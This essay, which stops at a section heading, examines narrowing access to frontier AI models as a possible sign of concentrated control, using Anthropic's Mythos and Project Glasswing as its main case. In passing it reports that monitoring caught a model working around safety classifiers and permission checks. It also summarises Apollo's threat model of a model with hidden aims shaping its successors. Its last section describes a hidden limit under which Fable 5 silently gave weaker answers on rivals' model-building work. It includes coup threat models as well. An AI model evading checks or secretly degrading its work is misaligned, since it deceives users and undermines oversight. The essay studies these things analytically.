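# Narrowing access to frontier AI models as a sign of concentrated control

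## What access to a frontier model means and why narrowing it may matter

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability at the time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build these models, and most people use them through a chat window or inside another program. The access people get increasingly depends on who they are. During 2025 and 2026, developers and governments held some of the most capable models back from the public, reserved others for government use, asked users to verify their identity, charged much more for some tiers of service than for others, and cut off particular customers and countries.

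There are two main explanations for restrictions like these. Under the safety explanation, a restriction is meant to prevent misuse or accidents. Under the control explanation, it is meant to keep a capability, and the advantage it gives, in few hands. Both can be true of the same decision, and sometimes neither is, since a company short of computing power will also ration its best model. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because a company would keep its model from the public whether it feared what criminals would do with it or wanted the model to itself.

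### Levels of access

Physically, a model is a very large file of numbers, the weights, which come out of training. Anybody who holds the weights and has enough computers can run the model, copy it and train it further. That includes training away its safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with specified dangerous tasks. Everybody else sends requests to a computer that someone else controls. From most power over the model to least, the levels run roughly like this:

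| Level | Who has it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the weights | The developer, or anyone at all if the developer publishes them | Running, copying and retraining the model, with or without safeguards |
| Use inside the developer | Staff, and the developer's own automated systems | Work with models that outsiders may not have or know about |
| Use with safeguards reduced | Trusted partners, organisations that a developer or government has chosen | Help with tasks that the public version refuses, such as probing software for flaws |
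| Verified access | Users who pass checks on identity, employer or purpose | A wider range of help than the public gets, usually under monitoring |
| Public use with safeguards | Anyone who signs up in a country the developer serves | General use, with refusals and filters in sensitive areas |
| No access | Everyone else | At most, products that other people make with the model |

The middle rows overlap in practice. A developer may switch off some of the filters for a security researcher after checking who employs them. The top row is unusual too, because a developer that publishes its model's weights (making it an "open-weight" model) gives the whole public that level of access at once.

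Researchers more often sort models by the channel of release. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, laid out six steps: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a website or app, access through an API (an interface that lets other software send requests), downloadable, and fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, uses a similar scale, citing the image generator Midjourney v7 as an example of hosted access and Anthropic's Claude 4 as an example of API access. These scales leave out differences among users of the same channel, which are most of the subject here. Two customers of the same API can have access to quite different things. Solaiman treats this as a further choice, between gated and public access, that a developer makes in addition to choosing a channel.

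An access tier sets who may use a model, with which safeguards and on what terms. One model can serve several tiers at once because many safeguards sit around the model rather than inside it. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5, which was publicly released in June 2026, has the same base model as the company's restricted Mythos, with added layers of safeguards that hand risky questions to an older model. A developer can open or close a tier without training anything new.

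Cloud providers and governments, as well as developers, can restrict access to a frontier model. Many businesses use a model through a cloud provider, a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that rents out computers and sells access to other firms' models. If the provider drops the model, those customers lose that route to it, even if the developer wanted to keep it open. A government can forbid sales to particular countries or people, require a review before release, or contract for a version that nobody else may have. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, says countries that depend on American frontier models risk having the United States withhold them at will. Because any of these parties can restrict access, one may announce a restriction that another wanted.

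### Structured access

Developers were already limiting access to their models for safety reasons when Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) named the practice and gave it a theory. Until then, AI researchers had mostly argued about whether to publish the weights, the code, the paper, or some portion of them. Shevlane objected that withholding part of a set of instructions seldom separates good uses from bad ones, because people end up knowing either too little to use the technology or enough to use it for anything. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers released without the last piece of code for producing text because its output was often offensive. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute online had all of its capabilities.

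A model is a tool as well as a body of information, so its owner can let others use it without giving away the design. Shevlane compares this kind of access to a keycard that opens certain rooms in a building. Providing it safely takes two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what, and they can be technical or administrative. A developer that doesn't want its model making medical diagnoses could remove medical text from the training data, or it could turn away customers who plan to use the model for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls keep users from getting around these limits by altering or copying the model. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and it may cap the number of requests to prevent anyone from training a copy on the model's answers.

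Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI opened to approved users in 2020. OpenAI sorted proposed uses into those it considered generally safe, those it banned (such as spam) and those it would judge case by case. It could monitor customers' use and block those who broke the rules. It could also change its decisions about access later, whereas a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. Being able to change course is important when nobody can forecast what a new model will be good for.

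That chapter describes vetting, tiers, quotas, monitoring and revocation, the tools used in nearly every access restriction since. They would work equally well for a company seeking exclusivity. Shevlane acknowledged this, noting that OpenAI's arrangement for GPT-3 had partly commercial motives and devoting a section to the criticism that structured access centralises power.

He replies, first, that governments or independent bodies could set the rules by which developers grant access, much as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors. Second, he argues that giving everyone a technology does not give everyone power. Each user of an open model can do as they like with it but has no say over what others do. The weak also don't necessarily gain the most. When handcuffs become widely available, the police keep the power to arrest people, and an employee cannot use workplace surveillance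 software on the boss. Structured access could even restrain the powerful, by denying a model to a government that wants it for repression.

The second part seems right, but it shows only that open access may fail to spread power. Whether restricted access concentrates power depends on who writes the rules, which makes the first part important. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the schemes of Shevlane, Solaiman, and Seger and colleagues as decisions a developer makes about its own interface, and proposes that regulators run the tiers instead. This is slightly unfair to Shevlane, who had himself suggested involving outside bodies. Solaiman says more bluntly that, by default, a developer that restricts access to its model is still making decisions that add to the concentration of power.

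### The safety explanation at full strength

The best case for restriction comes from computer security. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) note in *Beyond Glasswing* that frontier models have become very good at finding vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that let an intruder in, but have done much less to speed up repairs. Somebody has to write each patch and test that it breaks nothing, and then administrators everywhere have to test it again on their own systems before installing it. Skipping the tests is also dangerous. In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world.

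If a model that finds software flaws faster than people can fix them is released to everyone at once, attackers can use each flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders work through a growing queue. If the model goes first to the people who maintain the most widely used software, they can fix the worst flaws before attackers learn of them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos to a small group of organisations in April 2026, follows this reasoning. *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), had already named the general aim "differential access". It says developers should promote wide access to lower-risk capabilities and reserve controlled distribution for riskier ones.

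Such a head start is temporary. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner distinguishes between policies that target the frontier, wherever it is, and policies that target a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. The first model to reach a given capability is extremely expensive to train. Matching it then becomes much cheaper, and a task that once took a world-class computing cluster may run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer. She would use it to rework the security of critical infrastructure, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment, and she favours keeping new frontier models private in the meantime. She thinks an indefinite restriction would become more invasive and less effective every year.

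So the best safety argument for restricting a model supports restricting it temporarily. Toner applies that argument only to misuse by people, however. Someone who worries that a model might escape its developer's control has a reason to restrict it for longer, but that worry applies just as much to internal deployment, where the developer uses the model for its own work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, raises the possibility that developers run their internal systems under fewer safety constraints than their public ones, but calls this speculative because outsiders can see so little.

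Even for hacking, the size of the danger is disputed. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point to automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program streams of odd input until something breaks. Such tools have been better than unaided humans at finding flaws for years. Anyone can download them, and they became a mainstay of defence. If that history is a guide, the marginal risk of a new model (the danger it adds beyond what people can already do with other tools) may be smaller than its raw ability suggests. Ee and Kraprayoon favour managed access but acknowledge that it delays useful products, divides organisations into haves and have-nots, and makes a developer's claims about its model difficult to verify. They also doubt that access alone does much for a hospital or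 a water utility that has no staff who can use the model.

### The argument from exclusive access

The case for alarm owes most to Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, whose *AI-Enabled Coups* came out in April 2025 from Forethought, a research organisation. They ask how a small group could use AI to seize power. Exclusive access to powerful capabilities is one of their three main risk factors, alongside AI systems that are loyal to a leader personally and AI systems with secret loyalties. Set out in steps, the argument about exclusive access runs:

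1. AI systems come to outperform human experts at things that help in taking power, including weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking.
2. A few people at the head of a company or a government gain sole use of the best systems. Only a few organisations work at the frontier as it is, and their leaders could cite security or productivity as grounds for keeping the strongest models to themselves.
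3. Those people then need far less cooperation. Even dictators have depended on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order or tell a journalist. AI systems can take over their work.
4. Nobody outside has a comparable system, or can find out in time what the group is doing with its own.
5. The group can therefore take, or hold on to, power that would otherwise have been out of its reach.

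One of their routes is through the armed forces. Once armies rely on autonomous weapons, a group with superior hacking ability could disable some of the weapons and take over others. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene, so the group would not need enough force to win a war.

Narrowed access matters to this argument because, early on, sole use of a capability would look to outsiders like any other restricted release. Davidson and colleagues expect the people at the top to ask for exclusive access on security grounds, but people restricting access for honest safety reasons would cite security too. The stated reason for a restriction is therefore rather weak evidence of whether its purpose is safety or sole use.

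Most published concerns about access are about something milder than a coup. The Stimson Center fears that gated releases and export controls will leave a few companies and US agencies deciding who may use AI and what answers they get. Kapoor and Narayanan describe how a sincere safety policy could lead to the same result. Because rivals and open-weight models keep catching up, a government determined to contain a capability would need increasingly strict measures, moving from voluntary testing to licences, then to limits on open models and perhaps on the movement of researchers. The control explanation covers both this outcome and a coup, but evidence that a few firms are gaining commercial or political influence is only weak evidence that anyone could overthrow a government.

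### Which premises are in dispute

There is good evidence that others can match the leader. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection by a research group that measures AI progress, put the average lag of the best open-weight models behind the best closed ones at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In October 2026 it put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). On these figures, a group's sole use of a capability would last around half a year.

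These figures leave out a few things that affect how reassuring they are. They exclude models that outsiders cannot test, so a company with a strong secret model would have a longer lead than they show. Half a year may also be enough for a group that needs a decisive advantage only once. And access to the same weights does not give everyone equal power, because large models need expensive hardware. A company that runs a million copies of a model can do more with it than someone who downloads it and runs one. However, the more dramatic versions of the argument require a much bigger lead than anyone has measured. In Hadshar's later summary for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, one developer gains a huge advantage only if there is an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that the leader pulls far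 ahead. Much of the disagreement over exclusive access is about whether that will happen.

The claim that a small group will need fewer people faces a different objection. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that new capabilities reach the economy slowly, because organisations have to build products, change how they work and satisfy regulators. Replacing a civil service or an army would presumably meet the same obstacles. But they make an exception for attackers, who can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Their objection therefore applies to a group that wants to govern through AI, but hardly at all to one that wants to break into a military network.

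The best-supported premise is that outsiders cannot check companies' internal AI systems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist, what they can do or how a company is using them. Regulators need this information for oversight, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it. Restricting access makes the problem somewhat worse, whatever the motive, because it leaves fewer outside users who might see what a model can do.

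### Indicators, false alarms and misses

An indicator, as the word applies here, is something an outsider can observe that makes the control explanation more probable than it was before. Its worth depends on the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the observation is under one explanation than under the other. Six kinds of restriction are candidates:

- withheld models, which a developer has finished and uses or shares privately but does not offer to the public;
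- tiers that give some customers a stronger model, or the same model with fewer safeguards;
- versions that only a government may use, and releases for which a government picks the early users;
- identity checks, where users must show who they are, whom they work for or what they want the model for;
- price differences and quotas large enough to shut most people out;
- bans on individual accounts, and cutoffs, the withdrawal of access from whole companies or countries.

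A false alarm occurs when the indicator is present but the control explanation is wrong. False alarms are bound to be common, because developers test models privately before release, banks routinely check their customers' identity, and nearly every online service bans some accounts. Whether a particular alarm is false can also depend on what the observer was worried about. The Stimson Center accepts that Anthropic's initial restriction of Mythos was probably well meant and may have been right, but objects to the precedent because less friendly companies could exploit it later. An observer concerned with motive would call that a false alarm, while one concerned with where control will end up might not.

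A miss occurs when control of a capability is passing into few hands but the indicator does not appear. At the closed end of Solaiman's scale, only a select group inside the developer knows that the system exists, so outsiders have no announcement, waiting list or refused customer to notice. A company could also keep its public service cheap and open to all while its own staff used a far stronger system. Someone tracking only prices, identity checks and bans would not detect this.

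## Models withheld from the public: Mythos Preview and internal systems

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a developer withholding a finished frontier model from the public. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to members of its Project Glasswing programme. The public got a model of the same class 63 days later, on 9 June. Anthropic also disclosed when its own staff began using Mythos Preview, so outsiders can work out how long the company had nearly exclusive use of it.

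### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic wanted Project Glasswing to give the people who maintain widely used software a head start on attackers. *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners: the software and cloud companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received Mythos Preview. The terms allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for the work.

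Most of the eleven are obvious choices, since an intruder who can break Windows, iOS or Amazon's cloud can reach a large part of the world's computers. But Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are also investors in Anthropic. The names alone are poor evidence of motive, because a list made purely for security would share many names with one made to favour business allies.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, although the White House had opposed enlarging it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that a successful attack on each member's code could be catastrophic, and that for most members it could affect more than 100 million people. The new members included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, sectors the first group had hardly covered.

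A week later Anthropic launched a new model in two versions. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*) and gave Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing members as an upgrade from Mythos Preview. Both versions have the same weights, but Anthropic added classifiers to Fable 5 as safeguards. These separate AI systems pass certain requests, such as those about hacking, to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and notify the user. At launch, they did so in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing members use Mythos 5 with the hacking safeguards lifted.

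The classifiers also cover biology, chemistry and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). In the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model), Anthropic mentions further classifiers for work on building frontier models. It gives safety reasons for all of them, and the ones for distillation and model-building also protect it from competitors.

A US export-control order interrupted access to both versions later in June, but Anthropic kept the split, releasing Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, each with a public Fable counterpart. By then, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing useful work in cybersecurity or biomedicine could apply for Mythos through verification programmes. The two versions barely differ on most other work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives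 scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a set of scientific research tasks. Anthropic had moved from withholding a whole model in April to withholding certain uses of a model that anyone could buy by November.

### The evidence for withholding it

Anthropic justifies restricting Mythos Preview mainly by the model's ability to write exploits, working code that uses a vulnerability to do something the program's owner never intended. Earlier models had become good at finding vulnerabilities but could seldom write exploits. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names Mythos Preview's ability to write them as one of the main reasons for its limited release.

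*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by Anthropic's red team, the staff who test its models for dangerous abilities. Given a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview turned them into working exploits 181 times, compared with twice in several hundred attempts for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. The team also ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, grading the worst crash on a five-step scale that ends with a complete takeover of the program. Opus 4.6 got beyond the second step once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth on ten separate, fully patched programs.

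The researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a security flaw, and left it to work. They had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain something interesting. They then gave each copy of the model a different file, starting with the highest rated, to keep many copies from finding the same bug. A final copy filtered out reports that were wrong or trivial.

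The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let anyone crash a machine remotely by sending it a malformed message about which data had arrived. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model in the evening for a way to run their own code on someone else's machine, and had a complete exploit the next morning.

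Outsiders could check only a little of this in April. Over 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, and publishing them would have helped attackers. For some of the unpatched flaws, Carlini and colleagues published hashes, short digital fingerprints of documents they promised to release later, so that anyone could then confirm that Anthropic had the findings when it said it did. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026), a software developer with no access to the model, traced the OpenBSD flaw. He found a patch dated 25 March, and the surrounding code was indeed about 27 years old.

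The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI had also built a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target.

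The fullest independent review is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It was much less sure that the model was a major advance in finding vulnerabilities. Reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Project Glasswing had also spent heavily on the search, and older models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities on a similar budget. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability. The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, where he calls the programme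 "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

Even if Schneier is right about that, the case for withholding the model still holds. A public release would have been dangerous mainly because of the model's ability to write exploits, and there is good evidence that this ability improved sharply over earlier models. Glasswing members mostly needed to find flaws, and a public model with a large budget might have done that nearly as well. The evidence therefore supports the restriction better than it supports the idea that members gained something unavailable elsewhere. Exploit-writing does help defenders in one respect, because a working exploit shows that a flaw is real and saves people from checking false reports.

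No rule required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. In the model's system card, Anthropic states that the decision did not follow from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and rates those risks as low. This slightly supports the safety explanation, because Anthropic gave up sales that its own policy would have allowed. But because the decision did not follow from the policy, outsiders had no published threshold for checking it or predicting the next one.

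### What the head start achieved

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of that severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

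Repairs went far more slowly in open-source software, much of which depends on volunteers. Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, rating 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, examined 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that about 91% were real but only 62% were high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

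Anthropic expected the number of patched flaws to grow, because maintainers conventionally get about 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it, and most of those periods had only just begun. It also thought its count was missing some patches that maintainers hadn't announced. But it conceded that Mythos Preview was adding to an already overloaded system. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report more slowly.

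Later counts suggest that the overload mattered more than the timing. The figures below cover flaws of every severity. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the number of fixes in May. The later rows come from the security company VulnCheck. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) covers September, and *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) covers November.

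| Date in 2026 | Findings reported by Anthropic | Marked as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | 202 |
| Early November | 37,966 | 217 |

Between September and November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 fixes. By then, the 90 days had run out for everything it had reported in May. In total, fixes amounted to 0.6% of all findings, but that count includes flaws that maintainers could not repair because nobody had told them. Fixes amounted to 3% of the 7,349 findings that Anthropic had made public by November, which is still low.

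These counts leave out most of the flaws found through Glasswing. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German review of VulnCheck's figures, points out that Anthropic's public ledger covers only the flaws it reports to open-source projects. The ledger does not include flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. The programme's total is at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), but outsiders do not know how many of those the partners have fixed. From what is visible, the head start helped organisations that had engineers to repair their own code, but did much less for widely used software that few people are paid to maintain.

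Anthropic released Fable 5 without waiting for the repairs. Its condition for release was having safeguards strong enough to stop the public from using such a model for attacks. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had yet to develop them and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. On 9 June it said its safeguards were robust enough. Participants in a bug bounty had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards for all kinds of requests, although AISI had made some progress towards one in a short test.

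The last test results may have arrived that week, or commercial pressure may have decided the matter. Either way, the haste is evidence against the control explanation, at least for the model as a whole, because a company that wanted to keep Mythos for itself and its partners could easily have kept finding fault with the safeguards.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI had withheld a model seven years earlier. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs of English, but published only a small version, citing the danger of fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students at Brown University had already trained and released their own copy.

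In *Claude Mythos*, the newsletter writer thezvi contrasts OpenAI's decision to withhold a model with Anthropic's. OpenAI acted from general caution about something it did not yet understand. Anthropic had much stronger evidence for withholding Mythos Preview because it could point to specific exploits for particular programs.

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 at first but released the weights within nine months, so anyone who took the delay for a bid for exclusive control would have raised a false alarm. However, OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through its own servers, and it has not published the weights of its best models since. Someone who looked only at GPT-2's eventual release would have missed that change.

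### Models that only their developers use

Mythos Preview had outside users from the day it was announced, but the public has seen only the results of some other models. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026), nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers presenting an internal Claude model's results on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reported that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. A panel of cryptographers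 found that the attack does not break the current American standards.

Mathematicians can verify a proof without using the model that produced it, but verifying it doesn't reveal when staff began using the model, how many of them have it or what else they do with it. This missing information could matter a good deal in cryptography, because if the attack had broken the standards, only Anthropic would have known until it chose to tell someone.

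Internal models can do valuable security work too. *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a $1.2 million run in which a model OpenAI had not yet released built 948 exploits, each able to give an attacker full control of a Linux machine, and wrote a patch for every flaw. Outsiders tend to hear about such models when the developer wants to announce an achievement or warn of a danger. A company using one for secret advantage would presumably publish nothing, so the known cases would look reassuring even if such alarming uses existed.

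*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 paper from the safety organisation Apollo Research, explains why internal use might need its own oversight. Apollo argues that a new model may be most valuable to its developer for speeding up the developer's own research, which can begin before the model is ready for customers. The model then helps build its successor, which takes over more of the work, while staff can check less and less of it. A model with hidden aims would have many chances in this process to gain resources or influence the next generation of models.

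Apollo is also concerned about the concentration of power. So far, companies have had to sell their AI to profit from it, so customers and competitors could see roughly what they had. If AI labour allowed a company to pull far ahead through internal use alone, outsiders might not notice until the lead was very large. Apollo recommended that developers extend their safety policies to internal use, specify who may use which systems for what purposes, and share information about internal capabilities with governments.

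Anthropic's disclosures provide a little evidence on the danger of losing control of AI models. The company was worried enough about Mythos Preview to hold its first 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely. Anthropic later reported that its monitoring of internal use had caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Nobody has produced comparable evidence of a developer using an internal model to gather power, but this kind of monitoring would not look for it, because the wrongdoer would be the person instructing the model.

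California and the European Union now require some disclosure about internal models, most of it to officials. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests. Developers must publish a report on a particular model only when they make that model available to others. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and such reports may be the most likely way for the public to hear about a secret model.

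Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories are expected to assess serious risks throughout a model's life and to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it reaches the European market. The Act largely excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes. Under the two regimes, developers publish how they intend to manage internal models but very little about which ones they have.

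### Measuring the gap between internal use and public release

The simplest measure of how long a developer keeps a model to itself is the number of days from first internal use to public release. Anthropic has given the dates for Mythos:

| Who had access | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff and selected testers | 24 February to 7 April | 42 |
| Glasswing members as well | 7 April to 9 June | 63 |
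| Total before public release of the class | 24 February to 9 June | 105 |

The length of the gap between internal and public access depends on which dates are chosen. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February, but some of them must have run it before then, if only for the alignment review. Anthropic also mentions "extensive internal use" of Mythos 5 before release, but its summary of the findings gives no starting date. Anthropic never offered Mythos Preview to the public, so strictly speaking its gap has no end. Fable 5, released on 9 June, is a new model and came without the hacking abilities that had caused the trouble. For someone who wants those abilities and has not passed a developer's checks, the gap had reached 258 days when Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, and it was still open.

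The length of the delay is also a poor guide to its importance, which depends on how far ahead the withheld model is. Three weeks' sole use of a model with a unique ability could matter more than a year's sole use of a model without one. Other companies' releases can shorten the lead during the delay. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, well behind the version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing members received but very close to an earlier internal version. A better measure would compare a developer's best internal model with the best publicly available model from any company, using the same tests at regular intervals. At present, only the developers could supply the data.

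An average across many models would be too low, because it could include only those that developers eventually released. The model behind the unit distance result has no public starting date, and if OpenAI later sold it under another name, outsiders might not recognise it. Outsiders also cannot see how many copies of a model a company runs for itself or how much computing power those copies get. They cannot be sure that staff use a version with safeguards, either. Anthropic, for example, has a "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview without safeguards, and ran some of its risk tests on it.

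Reports to governments are too infrequent to fill the gap. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before the announcement, less than half the usual interval between a developer's reports to California, so a period in which only the developer can use a model could begin and end between two reports.

### Who decides who gets protected

For 63 days, Anthropic decided which organisations could use a Mythos-class model to prepare for the attacks that such models make possible. Even someone who thinks it chose well can object that a private company should not make that choice. In April it described the chosen organisations in general terms, as ones that build or maintain critical software, but it published no procedure for others to apply or appeal. A hospital network or a foreign government's cybersecurity agency might reasonably have considered itself critical too.

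The figure of 100 million people that Anthropic gave in June favours companies whose software is used worldwide, most of them American. Few countries have 100 million inhabitants, so an attack that paralysed the whole government of Portugal or Kenya would not reach that figure. Anthropic did not use it as a strict cut-off, and protecting widely used software also protects the people in small countries who rely on it. But a government drawing up the list would probably have started with its own tax office and hospitals.

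The case for the head start is that Anthropic's alternatives in April were worse. Releasing Mythos Preview to everyone would have given it to attackers as well as defenders. Shelving it would have protected nobody, and Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. No public body had a procedure for deciding who should get access first, and creating one could have taken most of the time available. Willison, who was not given early access, considered the extra time for trusted teams a reasonable trade-off.

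This is a persuasive defence of an emergency measure, but it gets weaker each time the measure is repeated. In June Anthropic wrote that it expected to face such a challenge again, so it has time to agree on criteria with somebody outside the company beforehand. By November it had opened verification programmes that let security teams apply instead of waiting for an invitation, though Anthropic still writes the rules and decides on the applications.

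## Restrictions aimed at rival AI developers

One of Fable 5's safeguards limited the model's help with building other frontier language models, and at first users could not tell when it applied. Anthropic gains little commercially from the blocks on hacking and biology, but this limit also held back its competitors, so it is harder to attribute to safety alone.

### The hidden limit in Fable 5

Anthropic disclosed the limit on page 13 of a 319-page system card. It has since replaced the original text, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes it at length. The original text gave three examples of restricted work: building pretraining pipelines (the systems that run a new model's first and largest round of training), building the infrastructure to train a model across many machines, and designing chips for machine learning.

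Under this limit, Fable 5 still answered requests itself but did the work less well, and users were not told, whereas the blocks on hacking and biology visibly pass requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic listed three ways to do this: changing the prompt before the model processed it, using steering vectors to push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, or fine-tuning a small number of the model's parameters to make it worse at the task. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

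These figures are weak evidence of how much the limit matters. Very few organisations train frontier models, so a rule that kept all of Anthropic's rivals from using Fable 5 for that work might still affect only a tiny share of requests.

Anthropic later gave a practical reason for the secrecy, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible block by rewording a request until it gets through, so the block has to be broader and catches more harmless requests. According to Anthropic, a hidden limit can be narrower and ready sooner.

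thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepts this logic but considers the decision a serious mistake. Even if the limit affected only 0.03% of requests, many more users would suspect sabotage whenever Fable 5 gave an odd answer about machine learning. He would rather have a visible block that triggered ten times as often. He also points to a tension with Anthropic's own risk assessment, which lists a model undermining research at other AI developers as one way a public release could cause harm.

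Users would have had little chance of discovering the limit themselves, because a deliberately weakened answer looks much like an ordinary bad one. If Anthropic had left the paragraph out of the system card, the limit would probably have gone undetected.

### The backlash and the reversal

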